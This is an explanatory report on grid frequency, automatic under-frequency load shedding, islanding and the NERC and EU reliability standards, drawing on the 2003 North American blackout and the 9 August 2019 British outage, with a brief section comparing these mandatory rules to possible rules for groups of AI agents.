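# Load shedding, islanding and relay standards in power grids, and their equivalents for AI agents

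## Grid frequency, cascading failure and mandatory reliability rules

A power grid is a network of power stations, transmission lines and local distribution lines that delivers electricity to customers as the stations produce it. When a large power station or line fails, conditions change across the whole network. A few times since the 1960s, a local failure has grown within minutes into a blackout across several states or countries.

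Engineers limit that spread with protections set up in advance. Automatic switches disconnect blocks of customers when generation falls short, the network can break into smaller parts that run alone, and the devices that protect lines and generators must follow rules on when they may switch equipment off. The law requires these protections in North America and the European Union. Much of the North American law goes back to the blackout of 14 August 2003 in the northeastern United States and Ontario. The main account of it is the *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, whose creation the US president and the Canadian prime minister ordered the day after the blackout.

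### Why generation and load must match every second

Load is the power that customers draw at a given moment. Generation has to match it continuously because a grid stores very little electricity. In 2004 the Task Force wrote that electricity could not be stored economically in large quantities. Storage has grown since then, and European emergency rules now assign it a role, but supply and demand still have to balance from second to second.

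Operators also have little direct control over which lines carry the power. Current divides among all the paths between power stations and customers, in inverse proportion to each path's impedance (its opposition to alternating current). An operator who wants less power on one line usually has to lower output at one power station and raise it at another.

Grid frequency shows whether generation matches load. It is the number of cycles alternating current completes each second, 60 (60 Hz) in North America and 50 in Europe. Conventional generators are heavy spinning machines, and all those on one connected grid turn in step. When load exceeds generation, the missing power comes from their rotational energy, so the machines slow down and frequency falls. When generation exceeds load, they speed up and frequency rises. Frequency falls faster when the shortfall is larger and when the machines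 hold less energy. Because frequency is nearly the same everywhere on a connected grid, a device in any substation can measure the balance of the whole system without a message from a control room.

The usual measure of a power shortfall comes from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the continent. NERC's standard on emergency disconnection of customers, *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding*, defines imbalance as load minus generation, divided by load. An area with 10,000 megawatts (MW) of load and 8,000 MW of generation has an imbalance of 20 percent. Customers notice nothing while the area can import the other 2,000 MW, but if it loses its links to the rest of the grid, it no longer has enough power to meet its load.

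Frequency reflects conditions summed over the whole grid, so it doesn't show which line is overloaded or where voltage is low. After the line whose loss set off the 2003 cascade disconnected at 16:05:57, frequency across the eastern grid rose by 0.02 Hz, less than an ordinary fluctuation by the Task Force's figures. Voltage is more local because it depends on reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that sustains the electric and magnetic fields in motors, transformers and lines. Under heavy load, reactive power travels only short distances, so voltage can collapse around one city while frequency stays normal everywhere.

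### How one disconnection leads to the next

A protective relay measures current, voltage or frequency and opens a switch when the reading crosses a set limit. Engineers say that the line or generator "trips". Relays protect equipment that is expensive and easy to damage. Current heats a power line, the metal expands, and the line sags. If it sags into a tree, it short-circuits, and the relay has to disconnect it within a fraction of a second.

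When a line trips, the power it was carrying moves at once to the remaining paths and may overload a line that was well within its limit. If that line trips too, even fewer lines carry the same power. A cascade is a sequence of failures in which each one makes the next more likely.

Generators can fail in a similar chain, linked by frequency. At very low frequency, vibration can damage turbine blades, so relays disconnect a generator before frequency gets that low. This protects the machine but removes its output from a grid already short of generation, so frequency falls further, towards the limits of the remaining machines. Most of the rules in this field exist to manage the conflict between the owner's interest in protecting a generator and everyone else's interest in keeping the grid stable.

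The 2003 blackout had a slow stage and a fast one. From 15:05, high-voltage lines in northeast Ohio failed one after another, partly because the local utility had let trees grow too close to them. For about an hour, each loss was small enough for the system to settle again. Then the Sammis-Star line tripped without a short circuit, because its relay measured heavy current and low voltage, a combination that resembles a distant fault. Three minutes later, two more major lines were out, and the flow from Michigan into northern Ohio jumped from 200 MW to 2,300 MW. The rest of the cascade took about three minutes. By 16:13, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down. The blackout affected an area with about 50 million people and 61,800 MW of load. The Task Force estimated its cost in the United States at $4 billion to $10 billion.

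The cascade stopped partly because swings in voltage and current weaken with distance until they no longer trip relays. Dense high-voltage networks to the south and west absorbed much of what reached them. Line trips also cut the Northeast off completely from the rest of the eastern grid, so no more power could surge into it. The same kind of disconnection that spread the failure in Ohio and Michigan thus contained it at the edge of the affected region. Québec, whose direct-current links to its neighbours do not pass on frequency swings, had little disturbance.

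The Task Force concluded that people cannot stop a cascade once it has started. Operators in Ohio had an hour to act, but after 16:09 nobody had time. Anything that could limit the damage in those last minutes had to be in place already.

### The layers of defence

Grid operators assume that equipment will fail. Under the N-1 criterion, they run the grid so that it would survive the sudden loss of its most important generator or line. The NERC policy in force in 2003 gave them at most 30 minutes after such a loss to return the grid to a state in which it could survive the next one.

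Reserves cover ordinary mismatches between generation and demand, and the loss of a single large unit. NERC's *Frequency Response Standard Background Document* (2012) describes three kinds of control. Primary control is local and immediate. Governors, the devices that regulate a turbine's speed, raise output as the machine slows, and many electric motors automatically draw less power at lower frequency. In secondary control, a control centre orders more or less generation until frequency returns to its scheduled value. In tertiary control, operators redistribute output among power stations without changing the overall balance.

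Protective relays respond to faults faster than any control room, in some cases in less than a tenth of a second. When a relay isolates only the faulty line, the rest of the grid usually recovers within seconds. Problems begin when relays disconnect healthy equipment.

**Load shedding** disconnects customers when reserves cannot cover a shortfall in generation. Under-frequency load shedding (UFLS) does this automatically, in blocks, as frequency falls past set thresholds. In 2003 the North American schemes generally began at 59.3 Hz and could drop at least 25 to 30 percent of load in steps. The last step had to come before 57.5 Hz, where generators' own relays would disconnect them. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US regulator of interstate electricity transmission, explained in *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding and Load Shedding Plans Reliability Standards* (2011)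 that shedding too little load lets generators disconnect on low frequency, while shedding too much can push frequency above 60 Hz until they disconnect on high frequency. Planners typically leave hospitals, police stations and fire stations out of the blocks.

Europeans call the same measure low-frequency demand disconnection (LFDD), and *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2196* (2017) sets the order of steps in law. Generators with the necessary controls raise their output first, if frequency is falling slowly enough to allow it. Storage units that are charging must switch to generating, or disconnect if they cannot switch in time. Customers lose power only after these steps.

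The grid then separates into **islands**, parts that have lost their links to the rest and must balance their own load and generation. How an island fares depends heavily on whether it was importing or exporting power at the moment of the split. In 2003 New England had been exporting close to 600 MW to New York, so it had generation to spare, and most of it stayed energised together with Canada's Maritime Provinces. Eastern New York State, including New York City, had been importing. Its frequency fell below 58 Hz and automatic under-frequency load shedding (UFLS) removed 7,115 MW of load, but the city still went dark because generators were tripping and voltage was falling at the same time. The Task Force noted that UFLS does not work in an island where voltage is collapsing.

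If an island fails, operators have to **restart** it. Many power stations need outside electricity to run their own equipment, so recovery begins with "black start" units that can start without it. The European Commission's regulation distinguishes two kinds of restart. In a bottom-up restart, an operator re-energises part of its own system without help. In a top-down restart, it draws on neighbouring operators whose systems still have power. One operator is responsible for frequency in each restored region, and another for reconnecting two regions. After the 2003 blackout, some parts of the United States waited four days for power, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

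### From voluntary guideline to legal duty

For most of its history NERC had no power to enforce its standards. The industry set it up in 1968, in response to the 1965 Northeast blackout, and it relied on reciprocity and peer pressure. After the 2003 blackout the Task Force made 46 recommendations, and the one it named as most important was that Congress make compliance with reliability standards mandatory and enforceable. Congress did so in the Energy Policy Act, signed on 8 August 2005. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy Policy Act of 2005, P.L. 109-58*, the Act authorised FERC to certify one national organisation to enforce the standards. FERC's *Rules Concerning Certification of the Electric Reliability Organization* (2006) set the criteria, and FERC certified NERC the same year. Since then NERC has drafted standards and FERC has approved them or sent them back.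 Either can penalise a violation, with fines that the 2005 Act capped at $1 million per violation per day. On 16 March 2007 FERC approved 83 of the first 107 standards that NERC had filed. The European Union achieves a similar result through network codes, which are technical rules with the force of law as EU regulations. The 2017 regulation on emergencies and restoration binds the operators of transmission and distribution networks and the larger generators and industrial users on them.

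### The comparison with AI agents

An AI agent is a system, built on a language model, that plans, acts through tools, observes the result and repeats. Companies now run agents in linked groups, where one agent's error can become another's input. A binding rule for these groups might copy three features of grid rules.

Engineers fix the rules in advance, without knowing what will go wrong. NERC requires planners to show by simulation that their shedding scheme can handle an imbalance of up to 25 percent in each island they have identified, whichever line or power station caused it. European transmission operators had to design their defence plans by 18 December 2018 and have their own measures in place a year later. An inspector can therefore check a relay's setting against the plan while the grid is running normally, which is the main reason the duty is enforceable.

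The automatic schemes also act without a human decision at the time. People choose the thresholds, the size of the blocks and the exempt customers in advance, and a relay opens a switch when frequency crosses a threshold. Operators in North America and Europe can also disconnect customers manually, but this suits emergencies that develop over minutes. An operator may hesitate for good reasons, and the fast stage of the 2003 cascade left no time for that.

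The rules accept a small, certain loss to reduce the risk of a much larger one. Northeast Ohio had no automatic scheme for shedding load on low voltage, which was optional at the time. The Task Force judged, with hindsight, that dropping 1,500 MW around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis-Star line tripped might have prevented the whole blackout. That is about 2.4 percent of the load in the area that the blackout eventually hit. If the scheme had existed and worked, several hundred thousand people could have lost power on a hot afternoon without knowing that this had prevented a larger blackout. Operators who shed load by hand also have difficulty showing what they prevented, and the Task Force asked governments to protect those who do so under approved guidelines from liability and retaliation.

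## How automatic load shedding stops a frequency fall

Under-frequency load shedding (UFLS) opens feeders at ordinary substations. Feeders are the local lines that carry power from the high-voltage grid, each serving a few streets or a factory. According to NERC and WECC's *Joint Petition for Approval of Proposed Reliability Standard PRC-006-5* (2020), UFLS is meant to stop the frequency fall, help frequency recover and provide a last resort. (WECC, the Western Electricity Coordinating Council, is the reliability body for the western North American grid.) It works only if enough feeders open before generators are disconnected by their own relays.

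### One operation from start to finish

A relay measures frequency from the voltage in its own substation, typically by timing the wave over several cycles. When frequency drops below the relay's threshold, a timer starts. If frequency is still below the threshold when the timer runs out, the relay opens a feeder's circuit breaker, and every customer on that feeder loses power. Relays in other substations have the same threshold, so many feeders disconnect at almost the same moment and together make up one block. If load still exceeds generation, frequency keeps falling to the next threshold and another block loses power. Customers stay disconnected until the grid operator tells the local network companies to reconnect them.

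The total delay before load is disconnected is longer than the relay's timer setting. A stricter regional standard for the northeastern United States and eastern Canada, which NERC (2019) filed with FERC, defines total operating time to include the relay, any auxiliary relays between it and the breaker, communication links, and the time the breaker needs to interrupt the current.

Engineers can shorten the timer only so far, because a relay that reacts too quickly will trip on false readings. A nearby short circuit can cause a false reading by briefly distorting the voltage wave. Motors on a feeder that has just lost its supply can also cause one, because they keep turning briefly and generate a voltage whose frequency falls rapidly, as it would in a shortage. Relays therefore often have inhibit settings, which block a trip when voltage or current is abnormally low. The northeastern standard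 requires planners to review these settings at least every five years.

### How fast frequency falls

A short formula gives the speed of the fall:

rate of fall = f0 × d / (2H)

Here f0 is the normal frequency and d is the power deficit as a fraction of load. H is the inertia constant, the number of seconds the energy stored in the spinning machines could supply their rated power. In the formula, d and H must be on the same base, so the examples below assume the machines' rated power equals the area's load.

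Suppose a 60 Hz area with H = 4 seconds suddenly loses a quarter of its supply. Its machines store enough energy to carry the full load for four seconds, so the 25 percent deficit drains 6.25 percent of that energy per second. Rotational energy varies with the square of speed, so a small percentage loss of energy reduces speed by half that percentage, which is why the formula contains a 2. The machines therefore slow by 3.125 percent per second, or 1.875 Hz per second. This rate holds only at the start, before any customer loses power.

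### A worked example

Suppose this area has four blocks, each with 7 percent of the original load, at thresholds of 59.5, 59.3, 59.1 and 58.9 Hz. Relays disconnect each block 0.2 seconds after frequency falls below its threshold. Suppose also that nothing else slows the fall, with no governor response and no drop in motor load as frequency falls.

Frequency reaches 59.5 Hz after 0.27 seconds, and the first block opens at 0.47 seconds. By then frequency is 59.13 Hz, well below the second threshold. Opening the block leaves a deficit of 18 percent, which slows the fall to 1.35 Hz per second. Each later block slows it further. The table also shows the result for H = 2 seconds, where the same initial deficit starts a fall of 3.75 Hz per second.

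| Event | Deficit afterwards | Time, H = 4 s | Frequency, H = 4 s | Time, H = 2 s | Frequency, H = 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation lost | 25% | 0 s | 60.00 Hz | 0 s | 60.00 Hz |
| Block 1 opens | 18% | 0.47 s | 59.13 Hz | 0.33 s | 58.75 Hz |
| Block 2 opens | 11% | 0.57 s | 58.98 Hz | 0.39 s | 58.61 Hz |
| Block 3 opens | 4% | 0.69 s | 58.89 Hz | 0.44 s | 58.52 Hz |
| Block 4 opens | 3% surplus | 0.87 s | 58.83 Hz | 0.49 s | 58.49 Hz |

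With H = 4, frequency reaches its lowest point, about 58.8 Hz, after 0.9 seconds. By then the scheme has shed 28 percent of load to cover a 25 percent deficit. The 3 percent surplus raises frequency at 0.225 Hz per second, so it would pass 60 Hz about six seconds after the start and keep climbing. On a real grid, governors would reduce generator output, but a large enough surplus can raise frequency so far that generators disconnect, a risk FERC described in 2011.

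With H = 2 the lowest point is about 58.5 Hz, which is only somewhat lower. The bigger change is that frequency passes all four thresholds within 0.29 seconds, before the first breaker opens at 0.33 seconds. Load is shed in steps so that another block is dropped only if the last one was not enough, but here frequency falls too fast for that.

In the 25 percent case this does no harm, because the area needs all four blocks anyway, but with a smaller deficit it can shed too much load. Suppose the area loses 7 percent of its supply, exactly the size of one block. With H = 4, frequency is at 59.40 Hz when the first block opens, and it stays there. With H = 2, frequency has fallen to 59.29 Hz by then and stays below the second threshold of 59.3 Hz, so the second relay's timer runs out too. The area drops 14 percent of its load to cover a 7 percent deficit. In general, a relay starts its countdown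 before the previous block has opened whenever frequency falls faster than the gap between thresholds divided by the delay, which here is 0.2 Hz over 0.2 seconds, or 1 Hz per second.

### Choosing thresholds, blocks and delays

The top threshold has to be low enough that ordinary failures don't disconnect customers. Britain's grid operator holds reserves to keep frequency at or above 49.5 Hz after the failures it plans for, or to bring it back to that level within 60 seconds. Automatic disconnection starts lower, at 48.8 Hz.

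The lowest shedding threshold must be some margin above the frequency at which generators disconnect to protect their turbines. The northeastern standard defines that limit as a curve of frequency against time, and generator owners must set their under-frequency relays on or below it. Some older plants can't comply. A nuclear unit whose licence requires an earlier trip may set it no higher than 57.8 Hz. Other units that trip too early, and were already in service when the rule took effect in July 2015, must be matched by extra load shedding in the same island. The extra amount must be within 5 percent of the unit's average net output over the previous two years, plus the station's own load. It must be shed at a stage no lower than the frequency at which the unit trips, because otherwise the generator would disconnect before the load meant to make up for its loss.

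Between these limits, designers trade precision against speed. A single 28 percent block at 59.5 Hz would have stopped the fall from the 25 percent deficit at 59.13 Hz instead of 58.83 Hz, but in the 7 percent case it would have cut off four times as many customers as necessary. Smaller blocks fit the deficit more closely but need more thresholds in the same narrow band, which causes the overlap seen with H = 2. A longer delay makes false trips less likely, but in the H = 4 example each extra tenth of a second lets frequency fall almost 0.2 Hz further before the first block opens.

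The northeastern standard requires utilities with at least 100 MW of peak load to shed about 30 percent of their load in four blocks of 6.5 to 7.5 percent and a small fifth block. Smaller utilities have fewer feeders to choose from, so the standard allows them to use fewer, larger blocks. A utility with a peak load between 25 and 50 MW sheds 28 to 50 percent of its load in a single step.

Britain sheds load in nine steps, according to *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019* (2020), a report by the Energy Emergencies Executive Committee (E3C), which brings together the British government, the energy regulator and the industry. In England and Wales, the steps run from 48.8 Hz to 47.8 Hz, and each sheds 5 to 10 percent of demand, for a total of 60 percent. The steps extended down to 47.0 Hz until 2007, when a review panel narrowed the range to 1 Hz because it feared that the lowest stages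 would act too late in an extreme event.

### Schemes that react to the rate of fall

A fixed scheme treats every deficit alike until frequency has dropped far enough to show how large the deficit is, but the rate of fall shows this sooner. Rearranging the formula gives the deficit as 2H times the rate, divided by f0. A relay that measured 1.875 Hz per second and assumed H = 4 would calculate a deficit of 25 percent and could drop all four blocks at once, without waiting for the lower thresholds. Simpler versions skip the estimate and trip extra blocks whenever the rate passes a fixed limit.

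The weakness of this method is that H changes through the day as generators start and stop. If the relay assumed H = 4 while the true value was 2, it would measure 3.75 Hz per second, infer a deficit of 50 percent and shed twice as much load as the area needed. Grid operators know H only roughly. Ofgem, the British energy regulator, found in its *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020) that the grid operator had modelled the contribution of customers' equipment to inertia from eight sample events in 2016 and 2017, when inertia was higher.

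Adaptive schemes change the size or location of the blocks as conditions change. *AC-aware Optimization Framework for Under-Frequency Load Shedding* (2025) is part of this work and cites earlier designs, including one that predicts frequency a short time ahead from wide-area measurements and another that uses integer programming to choose which load to drop. Such schemes could shed less load for the same result, but they need data, and often communication, during the seconds when the grid is in trouble. They are also harder to inspect, because an inspector has to judge an algorithm and its inputs across many possible conditions instead of checking a setting against a plan. This probably helps explain why the northeastern and British rules still use fixed steps.

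### Great Britain, 9 August 2019

Britain's load-shedding scheme operated on 9 August 2019, and the grid operator, the regulator and E3C all published accounts of the event. *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019), published by the Electricity System Operator (ESO), the company that balanced the British grid, gives the timing. At 16:52:33 lightning struck a 400-kilovolt line north of London, and the line's protection cleared the fault in less than a tenth of a second. Within about a second, however, the Hornsea offshore wind farm cut its output by 737 MW, a steam turbine at Little Barford power station tripped, losing 244 MW, and small generators on local networks dropped about 150 MW. The total loss was 1,131 MW, but ESO was holding reserves for a loss of only 1,000 MW.

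The grid had 210 gigavolt-ampere-seconds of inertia, in effect 210 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy, against a demand of 29 GW. With energy in place of H, the formula gives a rate of fall of 50 × 1.131 / (2 × 210), or about 0.135 Hz per second. That was fast enough to trigger relays on many small generators, which were set to disconnect them at 0.125 Hz per second. These relays use a fast frequency change to detect when a generator has been cut off with a piece of the local network, which is dangerous for repair crews and equipment. The grid was still whole, but the relays disconnected about another 350 MW. Ofgem put the figure at up to 430 MW and called these trips unnecessary.

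In August, a loss of 1,000 MW would have kept the rate of change under the limit, at 0.119 Hz per second, but an extra 131 MW was enough to exceed it. On 1 July, with slightly less inertia, the grid had lost exactly 1,000 MW when a cable from Belgium tripped. The formula gives 0.124 Hz per second for that event, and frequency stayed above 49.5 Hz. Such a small margin is a good reason to be careful with rate of change as a trip signal, whether it disconnects generators or customers.

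Reserves stopped the fall at 49.1 Hz after 25 seconds, and frequency slowly recovered to 49.2 Hz. Then a gas turbine at Little Barford tripped, removing 210 MW, and more small generators disconnected at 49 Hz. Some of them may have had obsolete settings, since the code for local networks had lowered the trip level for generators above 5 MW to 47 Hz in 2010. The small generators disconnected before any customers did, but the scheme depends on shedding customers first.

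At 16:53:49, about 76 seconds after the lightning, frequency fell below 48.8 Hz and the first stage of load shedding operated. ESO counted 931 MW and 1,152,878 customers disconnected. Ofgem later put the net reduction in load at 892 MW. Frequency was back above 48.8 Hz within 200 milliseconds, and it returned to 50 Hz by 16:57 after ESO had called up another 1,240 MW. The last customers had power again at 17:37.

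The scheme worked, but not entirely as designed. Stage one should disconnect 5 percent of demand, and the companies disconnected about 4 percent. (ESO's figure is 3.2 percent, measured against national transmission demand.) Some relays never operated. E3C suggested that frequency had not stayed below 48.8 Hz long enough, and Ofgem suggested that some relays would have tripped if it had fallen slightly lower, within the tolerance the rules allow. In Scotland, where disconnection should begin at 48.5 Hz, a wrongly set relay scheme disconnected 22 MW at 48.8 Hz. Two companies in southeast England reconnected customers before ESO told them to, because of how they had configured their systems. They agreed to pay £1.5 million into a redress fund.

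Load shedding disconnected about 900 MW of customer demand, but load on the transmission system fell by only 350 MW. Using simulations, ESO attributed the difference to the loss of about 550 MW of local generation at the same time. E3C thought the load shedding itself had most likely caused that loss, though it warned that the simulations simplify a good deal.

Shedding 350 MW was enough because the reserves were already covering most of the loss. Between the gas turbine's trip and stage one, frequency fell by 0.4 Hz in about 18 seconds, or 0.022 Hz per second. By the same formula, the average gap between load and generation over that period was only about 180 MW. If the gap had been 500 MW, stage one would not have stopped the fall, and the second threshold was only 0.05 Hz lower.

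### Customers who lost more than 45 minutes of power

Most customers had a short power cut, but the worst disruption came in places that the scheme had not disconnected. Trains of two modern types on the Thameslink and Great Northern routes shut down when frequency dropped below 49 Hz, although their overhead lines stayed live. *What happened on August 9th*, a summary by the UK Energy Research Centre, reports the rail regulator's finding that the trains' power converters tripped and that some stayed locked until a technician arrived with a laptop. Ofgem counted 22 such trains. According to ESO, the specification had called for the trains to keep running for short periods down to 48.5 Hz. Operators cancelled 371 services and part-cancelled another 220, and London's King's Cross and St Pancras stations closed for several hours. An oil refinery also shut itself down and took several weeks to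 resume full operation.

Load shedding cut power to some essential sites, including two hospitals, whose back-up generators started as they should. It did not cut off Ipswich Hospital, which press and officials discussed most. That hospital's own protection system had reacted to the disturbance. Newcastle Airport was without grid power for 18 minutes and ran its essential services on standby supplies. Booster pumps at one water company failed to switch to back-up power, and 3,000 customers had low water pressure.

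British rules did not protect any of these sites from disconnection. A relay opens a switch that serves a whole area, so sparing one hospital usually means sparing everything around it, and each exempt feeder means more load must be cut from others. Some companies had considered the effects on sensitive sites when choosing their stage-one feeders, but others had hardly done so. Ofgem wanted companies to avoid disconnecting critical sites in the early stages, but it put the main responsibility on the sites to maintain and test their own back-up supplies.

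The alternative is to hold enough reserve that the scheme never operates. E3C could find only one comparable event in 25 years, in May 2008. It estimated that reserve and response services cost more than £270 million a year, which consumers pay through their bills, and recommended a study of whether buying more of these services would be worth the money.

### Feeders that export power, and grids with less inertia

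The gap between 900 and 350 MW points to a problem that grows as more rooftop solar is installed. When a feeder loses its supply, the solar panels on it shut down too. Disconnecting a feeder with 5 MW of consumption and 3 MW of solar output therefore relieves the grid of only 2 MW. If the panels produce 7 MW, the feeder is exporting 2 MW to the grid, and disconnecting it worsens the shortage by that amount.

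In the worked example, suppose panels meet 30 percent of consumption on every feeder in the scheme. Each 7 percent block then gives only 4.9 percent relief. After the scheme sheds all four blocks, the area is still 5.4 percent short and, with H = 4, its frequency is still falling at 0.4 Hz per second.

Planners can allow for this only if they know the net load on each feeder when shedding occurs. The northeastern standard requires companies to report every year how much net load each stage would have shed at their peak hour. But a feeder with enough net load at the peak may have almost none on a sunny spring weekend. Britain's 5 percent requirement was based on winter peak demand, but the grid needed the load shedding on an August afternoon. NERC gave companies a year to rearrange their feeders before they had to comply with the revised northeastern standard, because local generation had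 already changed the percentage of load they would shed.

Solar panels, batteries and most modern wind turbines also connect through inverters, electronic converters that don't add inertia in the way a spinning generator does. As they replace conventional power stations, H falls. *Incorporating flexibility and resilience demand into capacity market* (2025) looks at how a market could pay for the missing inertia. It bases the required amount on the limit for rate of change of frequency, on the ground that breaches of that limit are more common and more severe in practice than an excessively low minimum frequency. The British event fits that view. Relay tests may still assume slower falls, though. Where a relay's speed depends on how fast frequency is falling, the northeastern standard times it with a test signal that drops by 0.2 Hz per second, about a ninth of the rate in the H = 4 example.

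Inverters can partly compensate, since they can adjust their output within a fraction of a second if programmed to. *AC Dynamics-aware Trajectory Optimization with Binary Enforcement for Adaptive UFLS Design* (2025) tested this response together with load shedding in simulations of a small network with six conventional generators. Frequency fell further and reached its lowest point sooner when inverters supplied 80 percent of generation than when they supplied 50 percent or none. The optimisation method still stabilised the network, without disconnecting load at points where local generation was feeding power back.

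That is encouraging, but a simulation has complete information about its own network. An adaptive scheme in the field would need to know which feeders are exporting when frequency starts to fall. When Ofgem asked the British network companies which local generators had tripped on 9 August, most could not say, because they recorded generation only every half hour.

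## What the load-shedding standards require

NERC's continent-wide standard on under-frequency load shedding, PRC-006-5, does not prescribe the four thresholds, block size and delay that the designer had to choose in the worked example. It requires planners to show by simulation that their scheme keeps frequency and voltage within set limits after a loss of generation of a specified size. The utilities that own the feeders must then install the scheme.

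The first version, from 2005, was much looser. FERC called it a "fill-in-the-blank" standard because it required regional bodies to develop schemes, but NERC had not filed the regional procedures needed to fill in the details. In 2007 FERC neither approved it nor sent it back, so nobody could enforce it. In May 2012 FERC approved a replacement, the first national standard with performance criteria that every scheme must meet. Version 5 took effect on 1 April 2021 and was still current in spring 2026, when WECC, the western reliability body, voted on a correction to the part that applies in the West. Alberta will adopt version 5 on 1 July 2028.

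### Choosing the islands

Most of the duties fall on planning coordinators, which each study part of the grid years ahead. Under Requirement R1, each coordinator must write down criteria for deciding which parts of the grid might break away, taking account of past events and system studies. R2 requires it to list the islands it will design for. The list must include every island the criteria pick out, any part of the grid that relays are designed to detach, and the whole region or interconnection treated as one island. The last item means every coordinator has at least one island to test.

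Island boundaries matter because planners calculate the shortfall as a percentage of the load inside them. Suppose an area has 10,000 MW of load and 6,000 MW of generation. If it separates alone, it is 40 percent short. If the planner assumes that a neighboring 2,000 MW power station will stay connected to it, the shortfall is 20 percent. FERC thought that load-shedding schemes would work better if planners drew islands where the grid was physically likely to separate, and it encouraged them to cooperate across regional boundaries.

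### The design disturbance and the pass mark

R3 sets the design disturbance, the failure that a protection scheme must be shown to survive, as any imbalance of up to 25 percent within a listed island. In the simulation, frequency must stay between a floor and a ceiling for 60 seconds, or until it settles between 59.3 and 60.7 Hz. NERC gives both limits as equations in Attachment 1, with time t in seconds and logarithms to base 10.

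| Time | Floor (Hz) | Ceiling (Hz) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 s | 58.0 | 61.8 |
| 2 to 4 s | 0.575 log t + 57.83 | 61.8 |
| 4 to 30 s | 0.575 log t + 57.83 | 62.21 − 0.686 log t |
| 30 to 60 s | 0.575 log t + 57.83 | 60.7 |
| After 60 s | 59.3 | 60.7 |

The permitted frequency band narrows with time because generators can tolerate a large deviation only briefly. After 10 seconds, the band runs from 58.41 to 61.52 Hz. Under a literal reading of the rule, a simulated grid still at 58.9 Hz when the minute ends would pass, even though the floor rises to 59.3 Hz immediately afterwards.

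In the worked example, frequency fell to about 58.8 Hz with H = 4 seconds and 58.5 Hz with H = 2 seconds. Both low points came within the first second, when the floor is 58.0 Hz, so the scheme passes that part of the test by 0.8 and 0.5 Hz. It would still fail if frequency did not recover, because the floor rises. The floor reaches 58.5 Hz after about 15 seconds and 58.8 Hz after about 49 seconds.

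The 61.8 Hz ceiling is harder to satisfy. After the last block opens in the 25 percent case, the 3 percent surplus keeps raising frequency, which crosses the ceiling after about 12.5 seconds with H = 4 and 7.4 seconds with H = 2 if nothing else reacts. The 7 percent case with H = 2 leaves a larger surplus of 7 percent, and by the same arithmetic frequency crosses the ceiling after 3.3 seconds. A planner therefore can't simulate the 25 percent case alone and assume that smaller losses will pass.

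Governors would act on the surplus, so the result depends on how the planner models them. New York's grid operator warned FERC that optimistic models of governor response can lead to wrong conclusions about the lowest frequency and how frequency recovers. FERC accepted that no model of a large grid is fully accurate. It said models should at least predict accurately how the system performs when load shedding operates, but it left the wording of the standard unchanged.

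R3 also limits voltage divided by frequency at large generators and their transformers, because a high ratio overheats their magnetic cores. The ratio may exceed 1.18 times its normal value for no more than 2 seconds in total, and 1.10 times for no more than 45 seconds. At 58.8 Hz, a voltage 8 percent above normal brings the ratio to 1.10. Load shedding can itself cause such voltages, because lines that suddenly carry less power raise the voltage around them.

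Under R4, planners must repeat the whole assessment at least every five years. Their simulations must include the real trip setting of any large generator whose own relays would disconnect it too early, meaning at a frequency above a separate curve in Attachment 1. That curve is mostly 0.2 Hz below the floor. "Large" means a single unit above 20 megavolt-amperes (MVA, roughly equal to megawatts) or a plant above 75 MVA. The simulations must also include any automatic reconnection of customers while frequency is still settling.

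### Installing the scheme and correcting it

R9 requires each utility to arrange for its share of load to disconnect automatically, following the planner's design and schedule. If the scheme calls for it, R10 requires transmission owners to control high voltage by automatically switching their existing capacitor banks, which raise voltage, their reactors, which lower it, or their lines. Under R6 to R8, which cover the data behind the design, utilities must report what they have installed, and planners must update a database at least once a calendar year and share it with other planners within 30 days of a request.

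An island often spans several planners' areas. R5 lets these planners coordinate by adopting a common design or assessing their designs jointly. A planner may also assess the island alone and, if the scheme fails, send the others its recommended changes, but this can leave a disagreement unresolved. FERC considered a similar problem with reviews of actual events, and asked whether the organisations that supervise the grid in real time should settle differences between planners. The industry objected that some of these organisations are also planners and would have a conflict of interest. FERC agreed and told planners to work in good faith.

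When an island forms and its frequency falls far enough to start load shedding, the planner has a year under R11 to assess how the relays and the scheme performed. If the planner finds a deficiency, R12 requires a new design assessment within two years of the event. FERC had suspected that this was too slow, since a faulty scheme could stay in service during that time, but accepted the industry's argument that complex events take time to analyse.

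FERC asked how soon a utility must correct a deficiency that the planner finds. NERC replied that R9 already covered this, since utilities must follow the planner's schedule. FERC thought the text was unclear and ordered NERC to make the duty explicit. NERC then added R15, which FERC approved in 2015. It requires a planner whose scheme fails the test to write a corrective plan with a timetable. R15 sets a deadline for writing the plan but no maximum time for carrying it out. One federal power agency had suggested a limit of four years from the event, while the utilities' trade association thought any fixed limit would be hard to enforce because deficiencies vary.

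The western version then omitted the new duty by mistake. Version 5 replaces R11 to R15 in the West with regional text that has no counterpart to R15. Crane (2026) wrote in *Notice of Ballot Pool Formation and Ballot for project WECC-0157* that the language had been "inadvertently left out". According to WECC's *Final Ballot Results* (2026), 47 of 67 registered voters voted on restoring it, and the weighted result was 100 percent in favour. WECC (2026) proposed that the change take effect in the first quarter after regulators approve it. Until then, western planners must assess their schemes but have no explicit duty to write a corrective plan when one fails.

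### What makes the text enforceable

Each requirement specifies who must act and has a "measure" that describes acceptable evidence of compliance. Each also has a risk factor, which rates how much harm a violation could do to the grid, and a table of severity levels, which grades how far the organisation fell short. Enforcement staff use both ratings when setting penalties. FERC reviews the ratings, and in 2012 it had NERC raise the risk factor for R5 from medium to high.

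| Requirement | Who must act | Evidence | Risk factor | Severe violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R3: design a scheme | Planning coordinator | Reports, program plans | High | Scheme fails all three criteria, or there is no scheme |
| R4: assess it by simulation | Planning coordinator | Dated models and results | High | Four or more of seven modelling items missing, or no assessment |
| R9: arm the load | Utility | Lists of armed load, relay settings | High | Less than 85% of the required load armed |
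| R11: review an event | Planning coordinator | Report or event data | Medium | More than 15 months after the event, or no review |
| R15: write a corrective plan | Planning coordinator | Dated plan and schedule | High | More than 2 months late, or no plan |

The severity levels for R9 leave little to an auditor's judgement. If a utility's share is 700 MW and it has armed 640 MW, it has reached 91 percent, which is a moderate violation. At 590 MW, or 84 percent, the violation is severe. The utility doesn't have to show that the scheme would save the grid, because that is the planner's duty under R3 and R4.

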